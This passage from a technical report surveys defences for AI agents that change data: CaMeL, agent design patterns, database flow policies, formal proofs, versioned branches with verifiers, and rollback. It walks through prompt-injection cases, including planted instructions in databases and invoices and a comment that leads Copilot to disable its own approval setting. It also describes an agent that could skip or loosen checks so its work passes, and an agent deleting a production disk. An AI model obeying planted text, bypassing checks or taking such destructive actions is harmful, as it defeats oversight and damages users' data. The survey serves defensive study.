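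CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so if the fourth call breaks a policy, the first three may already have changed data. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole program before any tool runs. It maps every order in which the steps could happen and tests rules about that order. One example rule forbids the program from cutting a computer off from the network without prior approval. A similar rule could require a phone confirmation before any change of bank account. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of it and can repair the program. CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs because it treats loops cautiously. It also can't test values that don't exist until the program runs, so CaMeL's own checks are still necessary.

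### Attack rates with and without CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, chat, banking and travel tasks and 35 attack goals. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, including Ilia Shumailov, who also worked on CaMeL, published newer figures in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026). They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents that delegate work to each other, then ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setup. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

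| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL greatly helped the two models that attackers manipulated most often. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test couldn't measure a benefit for it, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that adaptive attackers might still succeed. Flash Lite's low attack success rate may partly reflect limited ability, since it completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking.

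In these tests, CaMeL ran without any policies, so it protected only the choice and order of tool calls. The figures therefore don't show how well policies would keep a thief's account number out of an update that the program was supposed to make.

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate this with three agents that each run CaMeL: one coordinates, one queries a database and one sends messages. The user asks the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants over Slack, a workplace chat service. The database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating and database agents follow their plans correctly, but the coordinator then pastes the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treats the whole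 request as trusted, so it adds the email to its program.

Their extension, multi-CaMeL, has separate channels for instructions and data. Tags stay attached to the data, and the interpreter blocks any instruction to another agent that depends on a tool's output. The same problem can arise when a single agent reads back its own stored text, as in the earlier remarks-field example.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

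CaMeL is one of several designs that limit what a manipulated model can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, June 2025) sets out six patterns. Three of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL. All six patterns follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The tradeoff is that agents built this way are no longer general-purpose.

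| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still influence | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | If it is in the request, which listed action runs | Anything not on the list, or react to a result |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | The values in those calls, such as the text of an email | Add a step because of what it finds |
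| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and another step combines the answers | The answer for its own document | Tasks that don't divide up by document |
| Dual LLM | A planning model uses tools, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text | The contents of the variables | Plan around text that only the quarantined model has read |
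| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | Values, and which of the program's branches runs | Steps the program didn't anticipate |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The action taken before the removal | Use details of the request in its answer |

For the supplier mailbox, map-reduce would suit a question such as which of 300 emails report a new address. If one model reads all 300, a single hostile email can affect how the model treats the other 299. If a separate model reads each email, a thief can change only the answer for their own email.

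The protection depends heavily on how narrow the tools are. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant whose plan contains only two ordinary commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Planted text could still make the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public drive. Similarly, the plan "run an SQL statement" hardly restricts a database agent if the model can fill in the statement after reading untrusted text. With the plan "change the phone number of supplier 118", the model can choose only the new number.

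### The SQL agent, from naive to safer

One of the ten case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues covers an agent that uses a company's databases to answer questions, such as which of two products has the better sales outlook. The attacker may control the question or some of the stored data, and may want to extract, change or destroy data.

In the naive design, the model has full access to the databases and can run any Python code. It writes a query, reads the result and keeps revising its queries and code until it rates the answer as good enough. Employees don't need to know SQL, but an instruction planted in any row the model reads can change its next query.

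A safer design removes this loop. The model writes the SQL and the analysis code, and ordinary software runs both without showing the model any rows, so text planted in the database never reaches a model. The agent can still answer a question with one query and a chart, but it can't notice that half the sales figures are missing and try another table. If the designer adds a model back to judge whether the answer is sufficient, planted text may reach a model again. The design also doesn't protect against a hostile question.

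The next addition is a sandbox that gives the Python code only the connections it needs. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, this stops generated code from damaging other systems without making the agent less useful. But the charts and answers can still reveal confidential data. They consider sandboxing less urgent for SQL because it is a more limited language and databases have their own access rights. An agent that only answers questions could use a read-only account, which would prevent it from changing or deleting data and have almost no drawbacks.

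The last option is to check everything that goes into or out of the model. Asking a person each time would be impractical, because every question and every revised query adds more requests. Automatic filters scale better, but they raise false alarms and attackers can fool them.

An agent that writes data could use the second design for some jobs. For example, a model can turn "give all Danish suppliers 30 days to pay" into an SQL statement without reading any supplier's record. Merging duplicate suppliers this way would be harder, because someone or something has to read the names and decide which ones match.

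### Data-flow policies inside the database

CaMeL tracks values in the program that runs the agent. Summers and colleagues want the database to do some of this tracking, so that one set of policies covers every agent that uses it. Their early system, FlowGuard, applies rules to *provenance*, or how rows contribute to a query's result. Ordinary access rights determine who may read a table, while a data-flow policy can also depend on what a query does with the table's rows.

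One FlowGuard policy covers user accounts that may move from "Created" to "Verified". FlowGuard compares the old and new versions of each row and leaves the row unchanged if the move is not allowed. This stops a forbidden change whatever caused it, but it doesn't establish that the user confirmed an email address. FlowGuard can enforce such processes only if one column holds the status and no sequence of moves leads back to an earlier status.

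Another policy aims to keep planted instructions out of prompts. Every row has a "sanitized" mark, which is false by default for anything a user or an agent writes and becomes true after some cleaning procedure. FlowGuard drops any line of a query's result that draws on an unsanitized row. This rule is deliberately cautious, so a total over the whole supplier table would disappear if a single supplier's row were unsanitized, even though it would be hard to hide an instruction in a sum. The policy also wouldn't stop an instruction that the cleaning procedure missed.

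FlowGuard enforces policies by rewriting each query to include the check, so the database doesn't need to store a full history of where every row came from. In early tests on part of a standard benchmark for analytical queries, one simple policy barely slowed most queries. The tests didn't cover updates or large numbers of policies, and Summers and colleagues expect an organisation might eventually have thousands of policies.

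For the supplier table, the larger gap is in tracking data that comes from outside the database. If the assistant copies an account number from an email into an SQL statement, the database receives the number as part of a command and has no source row to trace it to. Only software that handled the email, such as CaMeL's interpreter, can tag the number as untrusted. Summers and colleagues acknowledge that FlowGuard doesn't yet follow data through several steps and outside tools.

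### What the proofs of November 2026 cover

Two papers by Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey use proofs instead of benchmarks. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with an imaginary *reference agent* that reads untrusted text as data but never obeys it. Both agents follow the same plan under the same monitor, software that allows or denies each tool call. An agent has *relative integrity* if the reference agent would also do anything an attacker can make the agent do, given the same trusted inputs and some choice of untrusted text.

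Dongol illustrates this with an agent that a user has told to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email:

- If the invoice contains an instruction to change the payee to Mallory and the agent obeys, the agent still has relative integrity. The reference agent would make the same payment if the invoice simply named Mallory as payee.
- If the agent obeys an instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 as well, it fails, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice.
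- If the agent obeys an instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards, it also fails, because the reference agent never deletes anything for this task.

A *fence* is a rule in the monitor that removes every tool a planted instruction could call. It must take effect no later than the first time the agent reads untrusted text, such as the email, because after that the model may already have obeyed. The tools may return only in a fresh session. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that under these conditions the agent leaks nothing that the reference agent wouldn't. This is the main positive result, and the integrity paper extends it to unwanted actions.

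A fence also blocks legitimate work. In AgentDojo's banking example, a bill contains a planted instruction to pay the attacker too. A fence on payments stops both that payment and the real one. A list of permitted payees lets the agent pay the bill and blocks payments to unknown accounts, but planted text could still make it pay a listed company twice. A monitor that refuses every call has perfect relative security, so designers have to test separately whether an agent can do its job.

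Approval by a person has a similar weakness if it is too general. If a user approves one email, planted text can make the agent send a different one first, which uses up the approval. Dongol finds that approval works better when it covers the exact call. An employee at the supplier company should therefore approve a particular account number for a particular supplier, rather than "one update".

The proofs are also a reason not to let a model decide who is genuine. In Tensor Trust, an online game where players protect accounts with prompts, the words "correct password" in square brackets got past 43 defences. These cases were selected, so they don't show how common the weakness is. The remedy was to compare the password in ordinary code. Similarly, the supplier assistant's quarantined model can extract an account number, but it shouldn't decide whether the email really came from Nordvik.

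Dongol checked the theorems with Isabelle/HOL, software that verifies each step of a proof. They still depend on several assumptions:

- The planner, the monitor and the user's inputs are trustworthy.
- The agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted.
- For the fence results, each planted instruction causes a single tool call, and the model obeys on a schedule set in advance, so it can't react to secrets or to the monitor's refusals.

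These assumptions exclude agents that choose each step as they go, as many coding agents do. The proofs also describe simplified systems, and real software may not match them. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands analyse the same kind of design mathematically. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the analysis found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influence. Suppose a program starts with the setting "no review needed" and changes it if an email mentions bank details. If the email doesn't mention them, the setting stays the same and may still carry a trusted tag, even though the email determined the outcome.

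### The cost of fixed plans and written policies

The main objection to these designs is that they make agents less useful, and good evidence supports this. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks without any attacks. It lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest.

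Most of the failures happened because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a search comes back empty, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already handles that case. Sometimes an agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a nearby date range or another machine, which the rest of the program then used. In a system that writes data, the same fault could put the German branch's new phone number in the Danish branch's record. So a design that protects against attackers can make some ordinary errors harder to catch.

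CaMeL takes more preparation too, because somebody must document the format of every tool's results. The planning model needs this to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was also significantly slower on AgentDojo than defences that only add prompts or filters.

Policies may be the hardest part of CaMeL. Debenedetti and colleagues concede that users have to write and maintain them. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible mitigation he has seen that doesn't just add more AI, but he is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. If the policies are too strict, users get repeated approval requests and start saying yes to everything. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their tests partly because any choice among the many possible policies would have been arbitrary.

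How much this matters depends on the job. A general assistant that handles a person's email, files and purchases would need policies for situations nobody has imagined. The supplier assistant has one table with a handful of fields, its manager can say which ones an email may change, and its sequence of steps hardly varies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about an email and calendar assistant, whose choice of actions should rarely depend on untrusted text. By contrast, an agent debugging a program has to react to what it finds, so a fixed plan would hinder most of its work.

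A company whose model already resists the benchmark's attacks may not want to complete fewer tasks in exchange for extra protection. It can use CaMeL only for the bank-details field and leave the rest of the work to a more flexible agent that has no permission to change that field.

Nobody seems to have published results from a company running CaMeL in production, but some products have adopted simpler limits of the same kind. GitHub Copilot's coding agent had to ask before running commands, but it used to be able to edit a project's settings file without asking, and one setting in that file turned off the need for approval. A comment planted in a program could make the agent change that setting and then run a command. Dongol reports that since version 1.104 of VS Code, the editor in which Copilot runs, the agent has had to ask before it edits those settings. This limit inconveniences users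 very little, since few of them need an agent to change its own safety settings.

### False values in permitted fields

When Dongol's agent pays Mallory because the invoice names her, the money goes to the wrong person even though every guarantee in the proof holds. The proof doesn't count the payment as a successful injection because an ordinary lie would have fooled the reference agent. Likewise, if the supplier company's policy accepts contact names from emails, a thief can supply a false one without planting instructions. The thief may then use that contact to make a later request for a new bank account look more convincing.

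Tags can't prevent this, because they record where a value came from, not whether it is true. If the quarantined model swaps two digits when reading a genuine email, the result carries the same tags as a correct reading.

The tags may still help after a false value gets through, because if the company saves them with each record, it can look up every field that came from an email it later finds to be forged. CaMeL's interpreter already tracks sources while a program runs, but the company would have to save the tags permanently and keep them attached when other programs copy the data.

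## Changes made on a copy and checked before release: the Bauplan data platform

CaMeL's interpreter can block the fourth step of a program after the first three have already changed data. A company can keep such partial changes out of its live data by having the agent work on a separate copy. Ordinary code then checks the copy, and the live data, which everyone else keeps using, changes only if the copy passes. If the agent fails halfway or writes nonsense, the company discards the copy.

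Bauplan, a New York company, sells a data platform that works this way. The platform is a *lakehouse*, which stores data as files in cloud storage and keeps a catalogue so that people can query the files as tables. Companies use lakehouses mainly for analysis. Much of this work involves *pipelines*, which are chains of programs that turn raw tables into finished ones for reports and dashboards.

### Commits, branches and merges for tables

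Bauplan takes its vocabulary from the version-tracking tool Git. Its tables use an open format called Apache Iceberg, in which each write adds new files and records a *snapshot*, a fixed version of one table. Bauplan builds three things on these snapshots:

- A *commit* is a permanent record of which snapshot each table had at one moment, with a link to the previous commit.
- A *branch* is a named pointer to the latest commit in a series. The branch called "main" holds the live data.
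- A *merge* applies the changes from one branch to another, all at once.

An agent commits its changes to a branch, and they reach the live data only when someone merges the branch into main. In an ordinary database, the commit itself changes the live data.

Suppose the live data includes a table of taxi trips, and an agent opens a branch. The branch starts by pointing to the same commit as main, so the platform copies no data, however large the table is. If the agent adds trips, the platform writes new files for those rows, and only the agent's branch refers to those files. A merge updates the catalogue so that main refers to them too. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *GitLake* that creating a branch takes about 80 milliseconds or less in 95% of cases.

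### How a branch differs from a transaction

A database transaction also hides unfinished work from other users and can cancel it. But a transaction that stays open for a long time makes the database keep old versions of rows it would otherwise delete, as Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026) explain in *BranchBench*. Transactions also have no lasting names, so an agent can't keep three attempted repairs side by side to compare them.

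| | Ordinary transaction | Data branch |
|---|---|---|
| Usual lifetime | Short | As long as the work and its review take |
| Who can read the unfinished work | The transaction itself | Anyone with access to the branch |
| After a failure | The database discards the work | The branch can stay open for inspection |
| How it ends well | Commit | Merge, after any checks and review |

The third row matters most for checking, because a verification program or an employee can query a branch like any other data, run tests on it and take a day to decide whether to release the changes.

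### An agent repairs a broken pipeline

In October 2025, Tagliabue and Greco published a prototype in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*. Their example pipeline combines taxi trips with city zones to make table A, then transforms A into table B. Some of its code uses pandas, a Python library for working with tables, which relies on another library called NumPy. Around the release of NumPy 2.0, programs that combined it with pandas 2.0 crashed. Tagliabue and Greco recreated this fault to break the pipeline on purpose.

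The agent could use three groups of tools. It could look up failed runs and read their logs, query tables and check their column types, and create branches and start new runs. It had no direct access to the stored files. The repair went like this:

1. A script starts the faulty pipeline, which crashes.
2. The agent reads the logs and looks for the cause.
3. It opens a branch from the live data, changes the package versions that the pipeline asks for, and runs the pipeline on the branch.
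4. When the agent reports that it has finished, ordinary code outside its control loop runs a *verifier*, a function that examines the branch and returns true or false.
5. If the answer is true, the branch may go into main.

Tagliabue and Greco name only two models. In a sample run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the tools as intended, from reading logs to running code on a debugging branch. They give GPT-5-mini as an example of a model that failed, and report that its failure caused no disruption or unsafe behavior. They say success rates varied greatly between models, but give no figures and don't say how many runs they made. They call the work a demonstration of feasibility rather than a benchmark.

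GPT-5-mini's failure did no harm, which is the more interesting result because the design is meant to make an agent's competence matter less. But an agent that can't finish a repair is an easy case for the design. A harder test would count how many bad branches pass the verifier when repairs run without errors but produce wrong tables, or when planted text has manipulated the agent. Tagliabue and Greco report no such test.

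### A passed test is not a proof

The prototype's name refers to *proof-carrying code*, a method that Necula and Lee (1996) introduced in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. It lets an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the computer, safely run code from untrusted sources. Whoever supplies a program must attach a formal proof that it obeys the kernel's published safety policy. The kernel checks the proof before running the program, which guarantees that the program follows the policy even if its supplier can't be trusted.

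In Tagliabue and Greco's version, the owner of the lakehouse sets the conditions and the agent is the untrusted supplier. Both methods rely on the idea that untrusted work can be useful if it has to pass a test that is hard to fake. The analogy is otherwise loose, because the agent attaches no proof and the verifier examines only the tables from one run, whereas a proof covers everything the program could do under the policy. A repaired pipeline that handles Monday's trips correctly may still fail on Tuesday's, so the verifier has to run every time the pipeline does.

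A verifier also checks only what its writer thought of. Suppose it requires table B to contain rows and have no missing fares. An agent could fix a crash by choosing compatible package versions or by dropping every trip that triggers the error, and both repairs might pass. Tagliabue and Greco acknowledge that their verifiers check what the business needs from the tables more than formal properties.

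Verifiers can be much stricter. In *Skill Issues*, Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues (2026) built 780 tasks for agents on Bauplan, most with programmed checks of the outcome. In one task, the agent has to build a table of subway journeys between each pair of stations. The check confirms that the new table is on the agent's own branch and not on main, looks for the required columns, then recalculates the whole table from the source and compares the two. This would catch dropped rows. But someone has to know the right calculation before writing such a check, which is realistic for a pipeline that worked last week and much less so for a new analysis. The check also doesn't verify the source table, so it would miss an invented journey there.

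### Contracts and all-or-nothing runs

*Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds *data contracts*. A contract specifies, in the pipeline's code, which columns a step receives and returns, their types and whether values may be missing. Suppose one step adds up a column of whole numbers, and the next step works only with whole numbers. If the source column changes to decimals, the addition still works, but the next step breaks.

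Contracts let software on the programmer's own computer find many mismatches before anything runs. The platform checks again that neighbouring steps fit together before it starts the pipeline, and it tests the actual data before saving any results. A contract can catch a missing column or a fare stored as text, but not a wrong fare of the right type.

The same paper deals with pipelines that fail halfway. Iceberg guarantees that a write to one table happens completely or not at all, but a pipeline writes several tables. If a run updates A and crashes before updating B, a dashboard that combines them will mix new data with old. Bauplan therefore does the following on every run:

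1. It opens a temporary branch from the target branch.
2. It writes all the pipeline's tables there.
3. It runs the tests and verifiers on that branch.
4. It merges the branch if nothing has failed, and then deletes it.

Readers of the main branch see either all the new tables or none of them. After a failure, the temporary branch stays open, so an engineer can examine the half-finished tables.

Temporary branches also stop agents from interfering with each other. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2026) compares this with the way databases let each user work as if no one else were using them. Each run reads the data as it stood at the start and writes to its own branch. A lakehouse also has to separate the programs, because one pipeline may mix SQL with several versions of Python. Bauplan runs each step in its own container, without internet access,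 and can restrict which packages a step may install.

Sheng and colleagues found a gap in the all-or-nothing rule using Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a system for states that break its rules. A run updates table A but fails before updating table B, leaving an open branch with a new A and an old B. Another agent starts a branch from that one, does unrelated work and merges into main. Main then contains the mismatched tables that the rule was supposed to keep out.

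Bauplan could close the gap by hiding failed branches. But keeping them visible can save work, because an agent could fix the second step and continue from the finished table A instead of recalculating it. *GitLake* describes the same problem months later and leaves the solution to future work. Tagliabue and Greco had answered a plain "No" to whether agents can damage production data, but the answer now depends on who may merge which branches.

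### Who controls the check

In Tagliabue and Greco's design, the lakehouse's owner writes the verifier. In the later design by Tagliabue and colleagues, a human engineer writes it when requesting the repair and registers it with the platform, which runs it independently of the agent. An engineer then supervises the merge. This arrangement is sound for a model that outsiders may have manipulated, because the agent neither writes the verifier nor reports its result.

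Checking changes before release works only if the agent can't bypass the check. An example in *GitLake* uses a single script to run a pipeline, call the check and merge the branch. An agent that writes such a script could leave out the check. Tagliabue and Greco propose denying the agent permission to merge into main, so that it can only write to a branch and someone else has to release it. The agent's credentials also must not allow it to edit the registered verifier.

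Contracts need more protection than that, because they are part of the code that the agent repairs. If a run fails because some fares are missing, the agent can fix the fares or change the contract to allow missing fares. A company could have ordinary code compare the contracts before and after a repair and send any loosened rule to an engineer.

The company also has to keep agents away from the underlying storage. A branch shares most of its files with main, so deleting those files destroys both. The agent at PocketOS deleted the disk that held the database, and any branch on that disk would have been lost too. Bauplan's agents work only through the platform's own commands, but an agent that finds a cloud storage password elsewhere could bypass them.

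Writing good checks takes time, and models can help. Schneider and colleagues had a language model generate their tasks together with the checks, and experts examined a sample. The team used these checks to improve the written instructions that agents receive, not to approve changes to a customer's data. A model that misunderstands a request could repeat the mistake in its check, so an engineer should read every check used on live data.

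Sheng and colleagues expect review to become the bottleneck as agents produce branches faster than people can read them. In a sample of Bauplan's logs from May 2026, merges made up 43% of all branch operations. Not all of those merges went into main, but a company that reviews every merge by hand could lose much of the time the agents save.

### When live data changes in the meantime

A branch gives the agent a stable view of the data, but that view gets older as the work goes on. If an agent and an engineer change the same table, the merge may conflict. In Bauplan's production logs, this happened in about ten of every 100,000 attempted merges. Sheng and colleagues explain that pipelines generate the tables, so conflicts arise only when two people or agents change the pipeline code at the same time, which is rare.

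That low rate doesn't account for a second problem, which resembles the sixth student in the university database. Suppose an agent opens a branch on Monday and builds a table of upcoming payments from the supplier table. On Tuesday an employee corrects a supplier's bank account in main. On Wednesday the agent's branch passes its checks and is merged into main. The agent and the employee changed different tables, so a comparison of changed tables shows no conflict, but the payment table still has the old account number.

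The safest routine would be to update the branch from main just before merging, rerun the pipeline and its checks, and merge before anything else changes. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes a more general solution, in which the system accepts a write only if the data the agent read has not changed. Either method takes more work when the live data changes often. An overnight pipeline may be almost the only process changing main, but a supplier table that twenty employees edit all day is a poor fit for either method. Sheng and colleagues say that their protocol, too, may be less attractive for very frequent or very small updates.

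### Independent evidence and similar systems

Bauplan's own staff wrote much of the evidence for the platform. Tagliabue and Greco both work there, as do at least half of the researchers on each of the later papers. Nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the repair experiment or checked the production figures, which are hard to reconcile. The January 2026 paper on contracts says that users had created millions of data branches. *GitLake*, published by the same six people in July, reports hundreds of thousands of branches in total in one place and hundreds of thousands of new ones per week in another. The figures may refer to different things, but an outsider can't tell.

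The code for the prototype, the Alloy model and the *Skill Issues* tasks is public, so others could test part of the work. In one of the few measured results, Schneider and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.0% higher on average with improved instructions, on tasks held back for testing. The score is the share of checks passed, so it doesn't show how many tasks the agent got entirely right.

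The best independent evidence comes from tests of other products. In *BranchBench*, Ang and colleagues at Columbia University tested six ways of branching a database, including the commercial systems Neon and Dolt, on five kinds of agent work. None finished all five within two hours. On a data-cleaning job of 200 steps, Dolt finished, but Neon completed only 26 steps because its cloud service allowed only 20 live branches at once. On a search through 1,000 possible steps, Dolt completed 170 and Neon 33.

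The benchmark didn't include Bauplan, and the systems it covered are designed mainly for frequent small updates rather than analysis. The failures occurred when agents opened dozens or hundreds of branches. A company that wants one agent to repair one pipeline needs only a few branches, and the benchmark gives little reason to think existing products can't handle that.

The method also works without Bauplan. A product called lakeFS offers branches, commits and merges for whole collections of data. Iceberg supports a routine called *write-audit-publish*, in which one program writes to a separate branch and another checks the quality of the data before it goes into production. Bauplan contributes by building the branch into every run, so that neither a programmer nor an agent has to remember to open one.

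### Payments and emails that no branch contains

A branch holds tables, so discarding it undoes only changes to tables. If an agent pays an invoice while working on a branch that the verifier later rejects, deleting the branch doesn't recover the money. Bauplan lowers this risk by cutting pipeline code off from the internet, so the code can't contact a bank. But the agent that writes the code may still have other tools, such as email. It also works with real data, so it could leak customers' details without changing any tables.

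The problem gets worse when agents try several plans at once and keep the best. *Atomix* (2026) points out that the rejected plans may already have had outside effects that restoring a snapshot can't reverse. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) describes a related fault called "contaminated speculation". One plan makes a temporary reservation and a second plan relies on it. The system then keeps the second plan and cancels the first, so the second depends on a reservation that no longer exists.

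*Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which a system can roll back, from outside effects, which it must delay, audit or compensate for. Delay fits well with branches. The agent can write its intended payments to a table on the branch, and a separate program can send them after the merge. The verifier and the reviewer then see every payment before any money moves. (What a company can do about a bad write after the merge is the subject of the next section.)

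Some tasks can't wait, because the agent needs the bank's or the airline's reply to decide what to do next. *Tracking State Footprints* argues that outside services should offer branches, which would require thousands of companies to change their systems. Ang and colleagues, in *Agentic Data Environments*, suggest simulating services that don't offer them. The agent could then book a simulated flight and continue its work on the branch, but the real flight may be full by the time the branch is merged.

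## Monitoring writes and undoing them: reversibility classes and rollback systems

Once someone merges a branch, or an agent commits directly to a live table, any bad write that passed the checks is in the data that everyone uses. Monitoring may still find it, but this limits the harm only if someone can still undo the write. A company therefore has to compare how long it takes to notice a bad write with how long the write stays reversible.

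### Two deadlines for a wrong account number

Suppose the supplier assistant enters a wrong account number on a Monday. The payment software pays invoices every Friday, and the company deletes old values from its log after 30 days.

| How the company finds out | Days after the write | Old number still in the log | Money sent | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alert on changed bank details | 0 | Yes | No | Restore the old number |
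| A weekly review | 7 | Yes | Yes | Restore the number and ask the bank to recall the payment |
| The supplier complains about unpaid invoices | 45 | No | Yes, perhaps several times | Ask the supplier for the number and try to recover the payments |

Keeping old values for longer would help only in the last case, and even there it wouldn't bring back the money. The company could hold the first payment to any changed account for ten days, so that the weekly review happens before the money leaves.

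The company should plan for the longest time a bad write could go unnoticed, not the average. If reviewers go through the log once a month and take a week to do it, a bad write made just after one review can be 38 days old when they reach it. If the system keeps old values for 30 days, the value needed to undo that write will have been gone for eight days.

A short recovery period can end before anyone notices a deletion. Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, which would have been ample at PocketOS, where Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes. But if an agent deletes a volume at 6 pm on a Friday and nobody notices until 9 am on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the recovery period is over.

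### Five classes of reversibility

The time left also depends on the kind of write. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from November, sorts agents' actions into five classes by how far someone can undo them. The examples below come from the paper's registry of 536 tools. R0 covers actions that change nothing, so its example only reads data.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
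|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Committing files in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Resetting the list of changes that Git will include in the next commit | Ask every time |
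| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for it | Running an SQL statement that changes data | Never act alone |

An ordinary SQL update counts as irreversible here because the tool commits each statement before it returns, so a later command to cancel the transaction has nothing to cancel. The registry also gives each tool the class of its broadest effect, and treats any unknown tool as R4. A company can lower some writes to R1 by saving the old values first. If the save fails, the write goes back to its original class.

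Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever restores it already has permission to write it back.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Undoing a change to an account number takes a log of the old number and an employee who may edit bank details. It also depends on timing, because on Friday the payment software sends money to an outside bank. The same write can therefore be reversed on Monday but is much harder to undo by the weekend, and a fixed label on a tool can't show that difference.

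The registry's labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Only 75 of these ratings matched the registry's, and 67 were higher. A company would do better to use the scale to classify its own tools itself.

The classes also did not reduce the number of approvals in the main test. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded attack-free runs and found that their software would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires it before every write. The software's default setting requires approval for everything from R2 upwards, which covers most writes. In 29 runs with successful attacks, the software would have stopped the associated action every time, while the simple rule would have stopped it in 18. The entire difference came from treating web page visits as a possible way to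 leak data.

### Snapshots and inverse actions

The crudest way to undo a write is to restore a snapshot of the earlier state, which also removes everything other people have changed since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the snapshot erased the second person's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved file with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was.

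If twenty employees edit the supplier table all day, restoring last Monday's snapshot would throw away a week of their corrections to remove one wrong number. An *inverse action* reverses just the one change:

```
UPDATE suppliers
SET bank_account = 'old number'
WHERE id = 118 AND bank_account = 'wrong number';
```

The last condition keeps the statement from overwriting a correction that an employee has already made to the account. Waghmare and Sufi tested this method in SQLite, a small database, and it restored the row without disturbing later edits to other rows. When someone had since changed the same row, the statement changed zero rows. The recovery software has to report when this happens.

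Undoing a write with its obvious inverse can still destroy data. In another test, an agent created a table and someone then added a row to it. Dropping the table to undo the agent's change also erased that row. Because the database then matched its starting state, a recovery test that only compares the two would count the rollback as a success.

### Compensating actions and sagas

Some actions can't be fully undone. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) give two examples. The sender of an email can only follow it with a correction, and the buyer of a ticket may have to pay a fee to cancel it. They argue that these limits on undoing come from the actions and not from the agent, so a better model can't reduce them once the action has been taken. A better model may still send fewer wrong emails. They advise designers to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel or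 by leaving irreversible steps until last.

Databases have a standard method for organising compensating actions, the *saga pattern*, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987. A saga divides a long job into short transactions and pairs each with a compensating action. An agent that orders parts might use this one:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve $5,000 in the budget | Release the reservation |
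| 2 | Send the order to the supplier | Cancel the order |
| 3 | Book a delivery slot | Cancel the slot |

If no slot is free, the software cancels the order and then releases the money. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps depend on earlier ones. Releasing the money first would temporarily leave the company with an order it might be unable to pay for.

Each step commits separately, so the database doesn't have to keep a transaction open for days. But other programs can see and use the result of a step that the saga later cancels. For example, a manager might read the budget between steps 1 and 3 and turn down another purchase for lack of money.

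A system can also check whether an action can be undone before taking it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe software that searches a hand-written list of actions for a sequence that would undo the agent's proposed call. It blocks the call if it finds no such sequence, or only one that scores too low. They tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, and it mostly fell for the stronger models. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, went from 0.660 to 0.541 on the airline tasks. The score measures completed tasks, not how much harm the blocking prevented, but a rule that permits only reversible actions does block some legitimate work.

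### Why compensation can fail

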